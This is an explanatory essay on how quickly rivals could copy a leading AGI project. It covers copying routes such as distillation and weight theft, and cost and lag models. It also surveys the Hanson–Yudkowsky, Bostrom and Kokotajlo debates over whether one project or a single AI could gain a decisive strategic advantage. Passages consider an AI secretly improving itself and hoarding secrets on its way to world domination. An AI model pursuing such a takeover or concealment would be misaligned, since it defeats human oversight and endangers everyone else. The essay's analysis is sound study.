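# Whether rivals can copy a successful AGI project, and how copying compares with inventing

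## What could be copied, and by what routes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches a well-educated adult across the whole range of cognitive work. Earlier systems did one thing, such as play chess or translate. Companies in the United States and China are trying to build AGI. If one succeeds, the others will want it too, and how quickly they get it will determine how long the first company's advantage lasts.

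A long lead might grow into what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom also worried that when the lead is very short, a developer may be unable to win if it uses any safety method that slows it down.

Whoever first reaches a given capability is the leader, and anyone trying to reach it afterwards is a follower. A follower may be a company, a state or a group of volunteers.

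### How developers make a frontier model

What a follower could take depends on how developers build frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Such a model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined in layers, with a number for the strength of each connection. Training sets these numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion weights. Ben Cottier estimates in *Background for understanding the diffusion of large language models* (2022) that they take up about 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable hard drive.

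The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the stages of building a model. Developers first collect text, images and other data, much of it from the internet, and filter it. In pretraining, they start with a network of random weights and run billions or trillions of examples through it. An algorithm adjusts the weights after each mistake, so the network gets better at predicting, say, the next word of a text. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers give the model examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good outputs and penalised for bad ones. A computer can often check the answers in mathematics and programming, so reinforcement learning on those tasks can run without a human judge.

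Engineers then add software to the model, such as a chat page, search tools and filters against harmful requests, and release it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Others keep the weights on their own machines and sell access through an interface, where customers send text and get text back without access to the weights.

Researchers compare the size of these efforts by training compute, the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took 4 × 10²⁴ and, more speculatively, that OpenAI's earlier o1 took ten times that. Training compute is only a rough guide to how good a model is, because a developer can waste any amount of it.

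It also leaves out the experiments, which take up most of a laboratory's computing budget, according to Epoch AI. Researchers run them to find out which algorithms work, and whether they still work at a larger scale. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 set of case studies from Rethink Priorities, Cottier estimated that GPT-3's final training run cost $12 million in computing, and that preliminary experiments and failed attempts brought the total to $49 million. A follower who knows which experiments succeeded may be able to skip some of the others.

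### The parts, and the routes to them

The finished weights are the most complete thing to take, because they are the product itself, ready to run, though they don't contain instructions for building a better one. The method is everything the developer decided along the way: the network's design, the training code, the mixture of data and the rewards. The data can be valuable in its own right, especially where people labelled it by hand. Staff also have tacit knowledge, which they learned by practice and no document fully records, such as how to tell early that a large run is going wrong. Finally, anyone who can use the product can observe the model's behaviour. A follower cannot get chips by copying, so it has to buy, rent or make its own.

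The simplest route is to read what the leader publishes. Bostrom distinguished openness about code, science, data and capabilities, and a developer can be open about one without being open about the others. DeepSeek released R1's weights and described its method in *Nature*, but it did not release the training data, according to Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025). Gibney (2025) reported in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that by September 2025 other researchers were trying the method on existing models and on subjects beyond mathematics and programming. But Bostrom observed that even a free idea takes time and effort to put into practice, so its originator may be the only one using it for a while.

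When a developer publishes little, a follower can study the product and work back to the method. OpenAI's o1 was the first reasoning model, one that works through a problem step by step before it answers. An expert told Fortune that by January 2025 open-source developers had been trying to reverse-engineer it for months. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics with limited public information came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

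By hiring a project's staff, rivals can learn things that its papers and products don't reveal. Bostrom counted the movement of staff and interns as an important channel for ideas, and Epoch AI adds gossip between researchers. People have moved in both directions, some from OpenAI to the smaller French company Mistral AI, and others from laboratories with few chips to ones with many.

A follower with only a customer account can query the leader's model and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of doing this on an industrial scale, through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). One of the three, Moonshot AI, has neither confirmed nor denied training its model Kimi K3 on such data.

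Stealing the weights would be quicker than any of this, since the thief could run the model as soon as it had suitable machines. Even if the weights had reached only a few people, it would be extremely difficult to verify that none of them had made further copies, according to *The Closing Window* (2026). A thief might instead take the training code, which would reveal a large part of the method. Rethink Priorities left leaks and espionage out of its case studies because, as of 2022, neither seemed to have played a part.

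A follower that gets none of these things may still learn that the thing can be done, which is known as an existence proof. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile, because once one laboratory makes a breakthrough, others realise that they could do it too and pour effort into it. Such knowledge can be valuable to a well-equipped rival, as GPT-3 shows. DeepMind and Google's AI laboratories already had the engineers, data and computing power to build a similar model. Rethink Priorities thinks they had not done so because they had not seen how useful it would be, or how predictably language models improve as developers make them larger.

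Followers usually combine several routes, and few try to make an exact duplicate. Rethink Priorities used "replication" only for a model with the same design as the original, trained from scratch, whose scores are within 2 percent of the original's. "Incremental research", in which a developer slightly changes an existing method and gets a comparable or better result, was much more common. Both count as copying in the broad sense that matters for how long a lead lasts. Copying in that sense means reaching a capability with help from what the leader did, showed, published, sold or lost, whether or not the two models have similar designs.

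### Copying and parallel invention

Two projects can also reach the same capability independently. From outside, this looks just like copying, because one product appears some time after a similar one. Telling them apart requires knowing how long the follower would have taken if the leader had kept quiet, which nobody can observe. Cottier, writing for Rethink Priorities, estimated that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3, another six months would have passed before anyone else developed a model with its capabilities or discovered the scaling laws behind it, which relate a model's size, data and compute to its performance. This estimate is close to a guess, since its 90 percent interval runs from one month to eighteen.

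Quantum cryptography offers an unusually clear case of parallel invention. According to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*, Seyoon Ragavan, a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and two University of California professors, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, proved the same result about encrypted messages that an eavesdropper cannot split into two readable copies. They submitted their papers three hours and 18 minutes apart, and neither side had seen the other's proof. But both had heard the open question at the same institute earlier that month and put it to the same AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Ragavan steered the model in two-hour stretches, while Ananth and Sahai ran it inside a system built to propose and criticise solutions. Ananth was not surprised by the overlap, remarking that "everybody has access to it".

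DeepSeek's work is harder to classify. Before R1, the company built a base model, V3 Base, partly from text gathered from the public internet. According to Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, DeepSeek's researchers acknowledged in their *Nature* paper that some of that text may have come from models made by OpenAI or other companies. If so, DeepSeek benefited from its rivals' work without setting out to, but nobody knows how much.

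A leading project can slow down rivals that try to copy it by guarding its weights and staff, but these precautions won't slow a rival that would have developed AGI without copying.

### Cost and delay

One measure of how hard a success is to copy is the cost of copying it as a share of the cost of inventing it. In May 2022 Meta AI Research published OPT-175B, an explicit attempt to replicate GPT-3. Rethink Priorities estimated that the computing for OPT-175B cost $6 million, including trial and error, compared with $49 million for GPT-3, a share of about 12 percent. These estimates are uncertain (the 90 percent interval for GPT-3 runs from $15 million to $130 million), and copying accounts for only part of the saving. Meta trained on chips up to six times as efficient as those OpenAI had used, so any developer, including OpenAI, would have paid less to build GPT-3 by waiting until 2022.

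The other measure is delay, which depends on what counts as a match and which dates are compared. Meta's replica appeared 23 months after GPT-3's publication, but DeepMind had produced a better model, Gopher, after seven. Publication dates can also mislead. Rethink Priorities estimated that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for about four months and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine.

Even with good dates, "how far behind" can mean two things, which the economist Li Gan distinguishes in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). Calendar lag is the time since the leader was where the follower is now. Catch-up time is how long the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped. *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals the AI Futures Project published in August 2026, puts China's calendar lag behind the US at about four to eight months, but the forecasters expect that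 China would need roughly a year to catch up if American development halted. Their reason is that much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, and a halt would end the supply of new ones.

Suppose a follower is 60 points behind the leader on some scale of capability and both gain 10 points a month, so the follower lags by six months. Of the follower's 10 points, 2 come from its own research and 8 from copying. If the leader then stops advancing, the follower's research still adds 2 points a month, but copying adds less each month because it closes a fixed share of the remaining gap, here about 13 percent a month. After six months the follower is still 19 points behind and gaining fewer than 5 a month. It draws level after twelve months, whereas it would have needed only six if all 10 points had come from its own research.

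Gan's simplest model gives the general rule. Let *G* be the gap when the leader halts, *a* the follower's own progress per month, and *δ* the share of the remaining gap that copying closes each month. Then

calendar lag = *G* / (*a* + *δG*)

catch-up time = ln(1 + *δG*/*a*) / *δ*

The formula for the lag assumes that the follower was keeping pace before the halt. With no copying, the lag equals the catch-up time, and the difference between them grows as the follower relies more on copying. Gan calculates that, for a 12-month catch-up time, copying must supply 94 percent of the follower's progress if the lag is four months and 58 percent if it is eight. Nobody has measured these shares, which are derived from the model and the AI Futures Project's estimates.

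Neither measure stays fixed as AI advances. In Gan's fuller scenario, where AI speeds up AI research, the leader takes 18 months to get from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. It covers the second half of that distance in the last three months, so when it finishes, a follower six months behind is less than halfway there. Catch-up time can also shrink while the gap in capability stays the same, because the follower's stock of chips keeps growing. If both sides pause and the follower secretly restarts, it needs 12 months to catch up if it restarts at the beginning of the pause, but less than six if it restarts two years later.

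## The case that rivals will copy a success quickly

People who expect rivals to copy AGI quickly usually argue from the history of other technologies. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, the blogger Scott Alexander points out that Thomas Edison, Karl Benz and Henry Ford grew rich from being early, yet every developed country now has electricity and cars, and the balance of power between nations hardly changed. Alexander expects the same of AI unless it can improve itself extremely quickly. If AI advances gradually, a country two years behind will have slightly worse AI, whereas a country that hasn't finished developing nuclear weapons has no weaker version to use. Alexander thinks a brief lead can still matter, because although America's enemies got the bomb soon after it did, its short monopoly was enough to win the Second World War.

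### Hanson's argument from sharing

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, made a more detailed case in late 2008, in a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on the blog they then shared. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects their posts and the transcript of a second debate in 2011. The two used "foom" to mean an AI suddenly improving itself until it far outstrips everything else. Both thought machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century and transform the economy. They disagreed about whether the growth would happen inside one project or across many at once, a question they called locality.

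Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It keeps the main improvements to itself and plans to enter most industries suddenly one day and dominate them. Hanson thought the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart was the real person who came closest to this. Engelbart had understood before almost anyone that computers could help people improve computers, and in 1968 his team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand professionals. But the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Hanson doubted that a few more insights would have made much difference, because a useful tool also needs "thousands of small insights that usually accumulate from a large community" of builders and users, which a project working alone doesn't have.

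In a post called "Shared AI Wins", Hanson expected AI developers with paying customers to follow the same path as builders of other new technologies. A new technology first appears in many incompatible styles. As people use it and learn what works, most builders settle on a common design, and competitors then make small changes that others can borrow. Hanson separated an AI's architecture, its overall design, from its content, the knowledge and routines that the design holds. If AIs improve mostly by gaining content, and developers share or sell it, the whole industry may grow very fast without any one project getting far ahead. Hanson compared a mind to New York, which has badly placed roads and subways. Someone could lay out a better city in the desert, but few people would move there, because a city is valuable mainly for the people and businesses already in it.

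Hanson also wrote that leaks and shared standards narrow the best competitor's lead over the rest, and that the lead widens if quality depends on a few crucial choices. He thought information had become leakier over time. Early humans displaced their nearest relatives, who could not copy language and culture. When farming spread, by his account, about half of the change came from farmers taking territory and half from neighbours who copied them and interbred with them. Edinburgh gained something from its early start in the Industrial Revolution, but it depended on the rest of northern Europe for supplies and customers, and others could imitate it. Hanson called these three events only "a useful, if weak, data-driven prior".

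### Bergal's warning

Twelve years later, Bergal (2020) could extrapolate from a busy field of machine learning. *AGI in a vulnerable world*, a post for the research group AI Impacts, considered what would happen if a very large number of people could build AGI. Bergal observed that large organisations were making most of the progress at the frontier, but that smaller teams followed closely and reproduced impressive results with far fewer resources. Bergal also doubted that the large organisations could protect their software from a motivated and well-funded thief. They could publish less, but the field had strong norms of openness, and a laboratory that broke them might struggle to recruit.

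Hanson and Bergal could agree that copying is quick, but they drew opposite conclusions from it. Hanson had found the prospect of sharing reassuring because it makes it harder for one project to take over the world. Bergal worried that if unsafe AGI is much easier to build than safe AGI, and individuals get much more computing power, many people may be able to build a dangerous system before anyone can build a safe one. Even if a safe system comes first, it may be unable to protect people from the unsafe ones that follow. Six months before Bergal's post, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson told Bergal and a colleague that he still thought it was too early to put much effort into the risks of AI. In the post, Bergal offers an intuition about the field, without measurements, and asks readers whether to take the scenario seriously.

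### Why copying should be cheaper

In January 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, told CNBC that Chinese developers would need months rather than years to close the gap with Western ones, according to TechCentral.ie's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). He said he had not yet seen them make a scientific breakthrough at the frontier. Dataconomy also reported him saying that inventing something is "about 100 times harder" than copying it, though he was not citing a measurement.

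Suppose a problem has 20 candidate approaches, of which at most one works. Ruling out a wrong approach takes 1 unit of effort, and building the right one takes 10. A copier who knows which approach worked needs 10 units. An inventor who knows only that one of them works has to try them in an arbitrary order. The right one is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so on average 9.5 wrong ones come before it, and the inventor needs an average of 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 units.

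A pioneer doesn't know whether any of the 20 approaches works. Suppose there is a 25 percent chance that one does. Then, on average, three out of four pioneers spend 20 units each rejecting every approach, and the fourth succeeds after spending 19.5. The average cost per success is 3 × 20 + 19.5 = 79.5 units. A rival who knows only that one of the approaches works spends an average of 19.5 units. Knowing which one works saves another 9.5.

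This affects who tries. If success is worth 50 units, a pioneer loses money on average, because the attempt costs nearly 20 and a one-in-four chance of 50 is worth only 12.5. Once somebody has succeeded, the same search is worth much more than it costs.

In general, let *N* be the number of approaches, *c* the cost of rejecting one, *B* the cost of building the right one, and *p* the chance that any of them works:

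cost per success = *B* + *c*(*N* − 1)/2 + *cN*(1 − *p*)/*p*

The middle term is the value of knowing which approach works, and the last is the value of the existence proof. The last term depends on how doubtful people were beforehand. It is 60 in the example, but it would be about 2 if everyone had already thought success 90 percent likely, and 980 if they had thought it 2 percent likely. Inventing becomes 100 times as expensive as copying, as in Hassabis's remark, only when that probability is about 2 percent. Companies already spending heavily on AGI presumably think it possible, so the bare news that someone had built it would save them less than it would save a sceptic.

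Neither of the two savings depends on *B*. If building the right approach costs 1,000 units instead of 10, a follower saves exactly as much as before, but it is a small part of the bill:

| What the developer knows | Cost per success if building costs 10 | Cost per success if building costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Only that there is a 25 percent chance that some approach works | 79.5 | 1,069.5 |
| That one of the 20 works | 19.5 | 1,009.5 |
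| Which one works | 10 | 1,000 |

When building is more expensive, knowing that success is possible lowers the cost per success from about 1,070 to 1,010, and even a copier who knows the method saves less than 7 percent of what the pioneer paid. The argument that copying is cheap is therefore strong only when most of the money is spent on searching rather than building.

It isn't obvious which of these describes AI. Rethink Priorities estimates that the experiments and failed attempts behind GPT-3 cost about three times as much as the final training run, which suggests that searching was the larger expense. Searching also costs more if a developer has to try an approach at a large scale to learn that it fails. If each rejection costs 100 units and building costs 1,000, the three figures become 7,950, 1,950 and 1,000, and the copier's proportional advantage is as large as it was at first.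 However, the example overstates the copier's advantage by assuming that what copiers hear about the method is correct and that they can build it as cheaply as the inventor did.

### Yudkowsky's reply and Hanson's answer

Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights would separate ordinary programs from a mind that could improve itself, and that one project might find them and keep them to itself. When asked in 2011 how many were missing, he guessed about ten, after ruling out one or a thousand. He pictured a team working in a basement, combining published work with some discoveries of its own to build the first AI able to reprogram itself. He suggested that such a team might not show competitors its key insights, just as a financial firm doesn't.

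Yudkowsky also doubted that projects could trade improvements even if they wanted to. AI programs in 2008 had such different designs that a programmer starting a new one seldom imported anything another program had learned. He argued that even two AIs running the same code would form their own concepts of an apple and build further thoughts on them, so neither could use the other's thoughts directly. An AI could change its own code far more easily than it could sell the change to a program with a different design. He granted that sufficiently sophisticated minds could trade abstract insights, but he expected an AI to be improving itself already by the time it understood AI theory well enough to do so. Each improvement would then help that AI find the next one, while its rivals still depended on human researchers.

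Hanson replied that Yudkowsky was treating the incompatibility of AI systems as permanent when it reflected a young field. Visionaries take incompatible approaches and academics have little reason to make their systems work together, but commercial developers try much harder to match standards. Hanson also did not expect a run of great insights long enough to take a system from insignificance to world domination. He reckoned that this would require some sixty doublings of power, whereas twenty insights that each doubled a system's power would multiply it by about a million. Yudkowsky thought this overstated the early growth required. He estimated two to six orders of magnitude, or roughly seven to twenty doublings, between the critical point and the AI's mastery of nanotechnology, which would supply much of the remaining growth.

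In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky held up a laptop and compared its two billion cycles a second with the 200 or so of a brain cell. A program that did what a brain does, but a million times faster, would do a year of thinking in about half a minute. Hanson replied that "lots of people have those machines in their basements". Fast computers help every project, so the winner would need a better design than everyone else's on similar machines. Yudkowsky said that Hanson was conflating two questions, whether such a large speed-up is possible and whether one basement would achieve it before the others. Only the second concerns copying, though Yudkowsky thought that a larger possible jump made it more plausible that one project would make it alone.

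Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about secrecy. Yudkowsky had allowed that the AI's climb might take two years instead of a week. Hanson pointed out that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult "but is hardly unheard-of".

According to Kaj Sotala's summary of the debate, included in the book, Hanson gave less than a 1 percent chance, and Yudkowsky more than 10 percent, that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Someone could agree with Hanson that such an extreme event is very unlikely and still believe that a large company could stay three years ahead of its rivals.

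### How the expectations have held up

Hanson has been right so far about common designs, and the wide variety that Yudkowsky saw at AGI conferences did not last. Nearly all leading AI models are neural networks, and most use some version of one architecture, the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Developers use it for text, speech and images, so improving it for one purpose often improves it for the others.

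Transferring what one model has learned to another has been harder. Engineers can attach an image model to a language model, and they can sometimes combine two models by averaging their weights if both were fine-tuned from the same original. They usually cannot combine language models this way if different companies trained them from scratch. A follower can train its own model on a rival model's answers, but this is closer to learning from a teacher than to copying part of the teacher's brain. Yudkowsky's point about the two apples was partly right, but the difficulty he described has been less of an obstacle than he expected.

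Hanson predicted poorly how AI would acquire its content. He admired Cyc, a project in which people typed common-sense facts into a database by hand, and expected serious AI developers to import its knowledge. Yudkowsky thought Cyc was nearly worthless, and today's leading language models make almost no use of it. In "Shared AI Wins", Hanson dismissed as "pure fantasy" the idea of reaching human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right architecture, which is roughly how developers made GPT-3 and its successors. But he had also told Yudkowsky that an AI would need to inherit big chunks of what humans have already worked out, and the models did inherit this, because their raw data was a large part of everything people have written. This helps followers, since much of that writing is on the public internet.

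Yudkowsky's favourite evidence is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 surpassed centuries of human skill at Go after three days of playing against itself, without studying any human games. He took this to show that accumulated human content is worth little. Hanson answered that he had always allowed for quick progress by narrow tools. Readers who have gone back to judge the debate still disagree about whether AI has advanced by large insights or small ones. Some see GPT-4 as hundreds of minor improvements on GPT-3, while others see it as the same simple idea with far more computing power.

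This record covers years in which people did most of the research, so it can't show whether sharing would continue after an AI had begun to improve itself. Yudkowsky expected sharing to stop at that point.

The biggest thing missing from the debate was the importance of training compute. Developers doubled the compute they put into the largest training runs about every six months between 2012 and 2020, and much of the progress depended on it. Yudkowsky had expected algorithms to matter much more than hardware, and guessed that a desktop computer from 2008, perhaps even one from 1996, could run a mind as capable as a person's. Hanson came closer when he wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI came when hardware grew cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously", and that future superintelligences would owe most of their abilities to content and computing resources.

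The need for compute makes a secret project in a basement less plausible, but it also weakens the case for quick copying. Hanson's reply about the laptops assumed that rivals would have machines as good as the leader's, and Bergal expected AGI to spread to very many people only if the computing power available to individuals grew a lot. If a training run needs tens of thousands of specialised chips, building is expensive for everyone, as in the right-hand column of the table, and a small team may know which approach works but be unable to build it.

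## The case that the first project can stay ahead

Even quick copying may be too slow if the leader's AI improves faster than rivals can copy it. Nick Bostrom made this argument in chapter 5 of *Superintelligence* (2014), where he considers whether one project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compares the lag between the first project and the second with the length of the takeoff, the period in which an AI goes from human level to far beyond it.

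### Bostrom's comparison of lag and takeoff

If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish it before the second one starts. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, perhaps without any of them ever getting far ahead. If it lasts somewhere in between, either outcome is possible.

Bostrom drew his examples of typical lags from six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop. The second country was about 49 months behind with the atomic bomb, 36 with the hydrogen bomb and 60 with missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. It was four months behind with satellites and with intercontinental missiles, and one month behind in putting a person into space. All six lags are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one.

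Lags used to be much longer (China kept silk-making to itself for more than two thousand years), and Bostrom thinks more surveillance might shorten them further. But a rival that has chosen a worse approach may need many months to switch to the better one, even if it can watch the leader closely. In Katja Grace's online reading group on the chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), one reader asked why a rival with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it. Another answered that the rival might take a while to accept that its own approach was losing, and that the code might be suited to different machines from the rival's.

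Two projects can be in takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. Suppose an AI needs a year to get from human level to superintelligence, and the leader starts six months before its rival. For the first nine months, human researchers inside and outside the project contribute more to the AI's improvement than the AI does. The AI then reaches what Bostrom calls the crossover, after which it contributes more than everyone else combined, and it reaches superintelligence three months later. At that point the rival is six months into its own takeoff, three months short of its crossover.

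Under an equation from Bostrom's previous chapter, a fixed lag can turn into a large gap. The AI's capability doubles every 18 months until the crossover. The next doubling takes only 7.5 months, because the AI is now helping to improve itself, and growth becomes explosive as the eighteenth month after the crossover approaches. If a follower goes through exactly the same growth six months later, the leader is 1.3 times as capable as the follower at the leader's crossover, 2.3 times as capable a year after it, and about 8 times as capable 17 months after it. When the leader is a thousand times as capable as it was at the crossover, it is about 260 times as capable as the follower, which is still six months behind. Bostrom offered the equation only as an illustration, and physical limits would stop the growth at some point.

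The argument is weaker before the crossover, when, as Grace noted, most of the improvement comes from the rest of the world. This suggests that the rest of the world is improving about as fast as the leader. People also disagree about whether the explosive phase will happen. Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, is sceptical that AI will improve itself so quickly when compute so often limits progress.

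### Kokotajlo's model of hoarded ideas

Many people who expect a more gradual takeoff think no single project could outpace everyone else. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in a guest note for Grace's reading group that a small group with better technology usually still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, so larger groups overtake it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete everyone else. By the same arithmetic, a project with $100 billion would need a 100-fold increase.

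The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied to this line of thought in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019). He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's expectation that AI will bring something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He still thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project, or a single AI, could gain a decisive strategic advantage, whether or not it chose to.

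Kokotajlo thought that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the world as it had been 30 years earlier. He imagined the Germany of 1939 arriving in 1910, and pointed out that iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If change is 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should be worth as much as a 30-year lead used to be, and if it is 100 times faster, 0.3 years (less than four months) should be enough.

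Kokotajlo himself said that this is an argument by analogy, and the analogy is loose. His examples are whole countries with their armies and factories. A commenter observed that an AI project would be more like one company 30 years ahead of everyone else, including the rest of its own country.

Kokotajlo uses a model to explain how a project could get far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world. In the model, each project discovers ideas and either publishes or hoards them. It can use its own hoard and all published ideas. Suppose ten projects each discover 10 ideas a month. Nine publish everything, and the tenth publishes nothing. The hoarder gains 100 ideas a month, 10 of its own and 90 from the others, while the others gain only 90 each. After a year the hoarder is 120 ideas ahead, although it made only a tenth of the discoveries.

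The gap would grow faster if having more ideas also made it easier to find new ones, and more slowly if the hoarded ideas leaked. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to increase only slightly during the takeoff, because the same kinds of people would still be working in the same kinds of institutions. England had tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but he thought a single project would leak much less than an entire economy. Bostrom had suggested that an AI doing its own research might keep secrets even better, since it would have no disgruntled employees for rivals to poach or bribe.

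Kokotajlo imagined the leading companies "going quiet" as the takeoff began, with the first a year ahead of the second. Leaks, spying and sales then cut the lead to six months. Kokotajlo equated this with a lead of 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but if change were 10 to 100 times faster than it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. For six months to be worth 30 years, change would have to be at least 60 times faster.

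### Whether a project can afford to hoard

Christiano objected that the model leaves out trade. A company can license an idea instead of publishing it or keeping it to itself. Most projects rely on technology that others developed privately, and they pay for it with what they earn from their own. A project that refused to sell anything would have less money for computers and for other companies' technology, so it would fall behind rivals that did sell. Christiano also thought that AI progress comes mainly from compute, energy, data and other software, most of which a project has to buy, and less from insights that a few clever people could keep secret.

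Kokotajlo answered that this was true in the long run, but that a project might need only a few years. As of 2019, DeepMind had never made a profit, and its parent company was covering losses of roughly a billion dollars a year. Investors would presumably be at least as patient with a company that seemed close to AGI. In the meantime, the company could buy what its rivals sold and still keep its own discoveries to itself.

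Kokotajlo partly conceded when another commenter, Wei Dai, doubted that even Google could pay for so much research without seeking short-term profits. In an economy growing that fast, a backer rich enough to fund the leading project one year might be poor compared with the next year's backers. Kokotajlo thought a government could avoid this problem by taxing the growing economy and spending the money on a secret project. Christiano, whose doubts were about companies, agreed that a major power might pull ahead of the others and eventually win a war easily, and that this could happen over shorter periods if progress accelerated.

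Wei Dai also suggested that a company could sell a service without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. AI developers already do this, although rivals can learn something by distillation. Selling may therefore reveal less about the leader's technology than Christiano's objection implies. The leader might not even be tempted to hoard it. Grace expected either selling or hoarding to be obviously better once a project knew its situation, and thought that a lone inventor of writing should probably not have kept it secret to seize power.

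### Leads in ideas and leads in months

A few months after publishing the argument, Kokotajlo found a mistake in it that none of the commenters had noticed. He had treated a lead measured in ideas as a lead measured in time. When everyone innovates faster, rivals need less time to discover as many ideas as the leader has kept secret.

In the example with ten projects, each of the nine rivals gains 90 ideas a month, so a three-year lead requires a hoard of 3,240 ideas. If everyone speeds up tenfold, each rival gains 900 ideas a month, and the same hoard gives the leader a lead of less than four months. The leader also adds to its hoard faster, by 100 ideas a month instead of 10. But a three-year lead now requires 32,400 ideas, and at that rate the leader would need another 24 years to reach that total.

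Kokotajlo compares projects that share nothing with each other to identical cars joining a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If most of the leader's progress comes from published ideas, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars equally.

Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a 3-year lead throughout the takeoff would be almost as hard as stretching a 3-year lead to 30 years in the twentieth century, and he withdrew the original argument. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for any project that kept it, and that a company might keep such a lead if it was doing about 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the beginning of a takeoff lasting several years.

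### A model in which rivals copy gradually

Kokotajlo's projects either know an idea or don't. In the follower equation that Gan published in November 2026, the follower copies gradually. The earlier calculation of catch-up time used the same equation with the leader standing still. Here the leader keeps moving, at *v* units a month, while the follower still gains *a* from its own research and closes a share *δ* of the gap *G* by copying:

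follower's progress per month = *a* + *δG*

If the leader is faster than this, the gap widens. A wider gap gives the follower more to copy, so the follower speeds up until it is moving as fast as the leader. The gap then stays at

*G* = (*v* − *a*) / *δ*

Once the gap has settled, the calendar lag is *G*/*v*, and the catch-up time simplifies to ln(*v*/*a*)/*δ*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader advances 1.0 unit a month, the follower's own research adds 0.6, and copying closes a tenth of the gap each month. The gap settles at 4 units, because copying then adds 0.4 a month and the follower advances as fast as the leader. The follower is four months behind and would need about five months to catch up if the leader stopped. The table compares this with the long-run result if AI speeds up research tenfold for the leader alone or for both sides.

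| What speeds up tenfold | Gap (units) | Calendar lag (months) | Catch-up time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 | 4 | 5.1 |
| The leader's research | 94 | 9.4 | 28 |
| Both sides' research | 40 | 4 | 5.1 |
| Both sides' research and the rate of copying | 4 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The leader gains much more time if it alone speeds up. If both sides speed up equally but copying doesn't, the follower is still the same number of months behind, but the gap in capability is ten times as large. If copying speeds up as well, the gap stays at 4 units and the follower is only about 12 days behind. The outcome therefore depends heavily on Kokotajlo's expectation that leaks and spying would hardly increase. AI might help rivals understand a stolen program or reconstruct a method from a published hint, in which case *δ* would rise along with the speed of research.

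The gap takes time to settle at these values. When research speeds up on both sides but copying does not, the follower at first makes quickly the same advances that the leader had made slowly. Its lag falls from four months to under three weeks, but is back up to two months after half a year and nearly three after a year. In a short takeoff, the lag might never fully recover. Kokotajlo had overlooked this shrinkage, but here it is temporary because the leader keeps making progress that the follower can copy only gradually.

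In the equation, the settled lag also cannot exceed 1/*δ*, or ten months in this example, however fast the leader goes, because the follower copies more as the gap widens. That seems to overstate how much the follower can copy when the gap is very large. In the second row, copying gives it 9.4 units a month, almost 16 times what its own research produces. Bostrom compared a follower in this position to a racing cyclist who has dropped too far back to shelter behind the riders ahead. The leader may have moved to a more advanced system, and its latest improvements may not work on the follower's older one. If the follower could absorb at most 2 units a month, it would never advance faster than 2.6, and its gap with a leader advancing 10 units a month would grow without limit.

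Gan's own calibration uses a fuller version of the model, in which AI speeds up research on both sides. It starts from the AI Futures Project's estimates, taken as a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. The model fits these estimates only if copying closes 10.6 percent of the gap each month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress. The follower's own research would run at only 13 percent of the leader's pace at the same date and level of capability.

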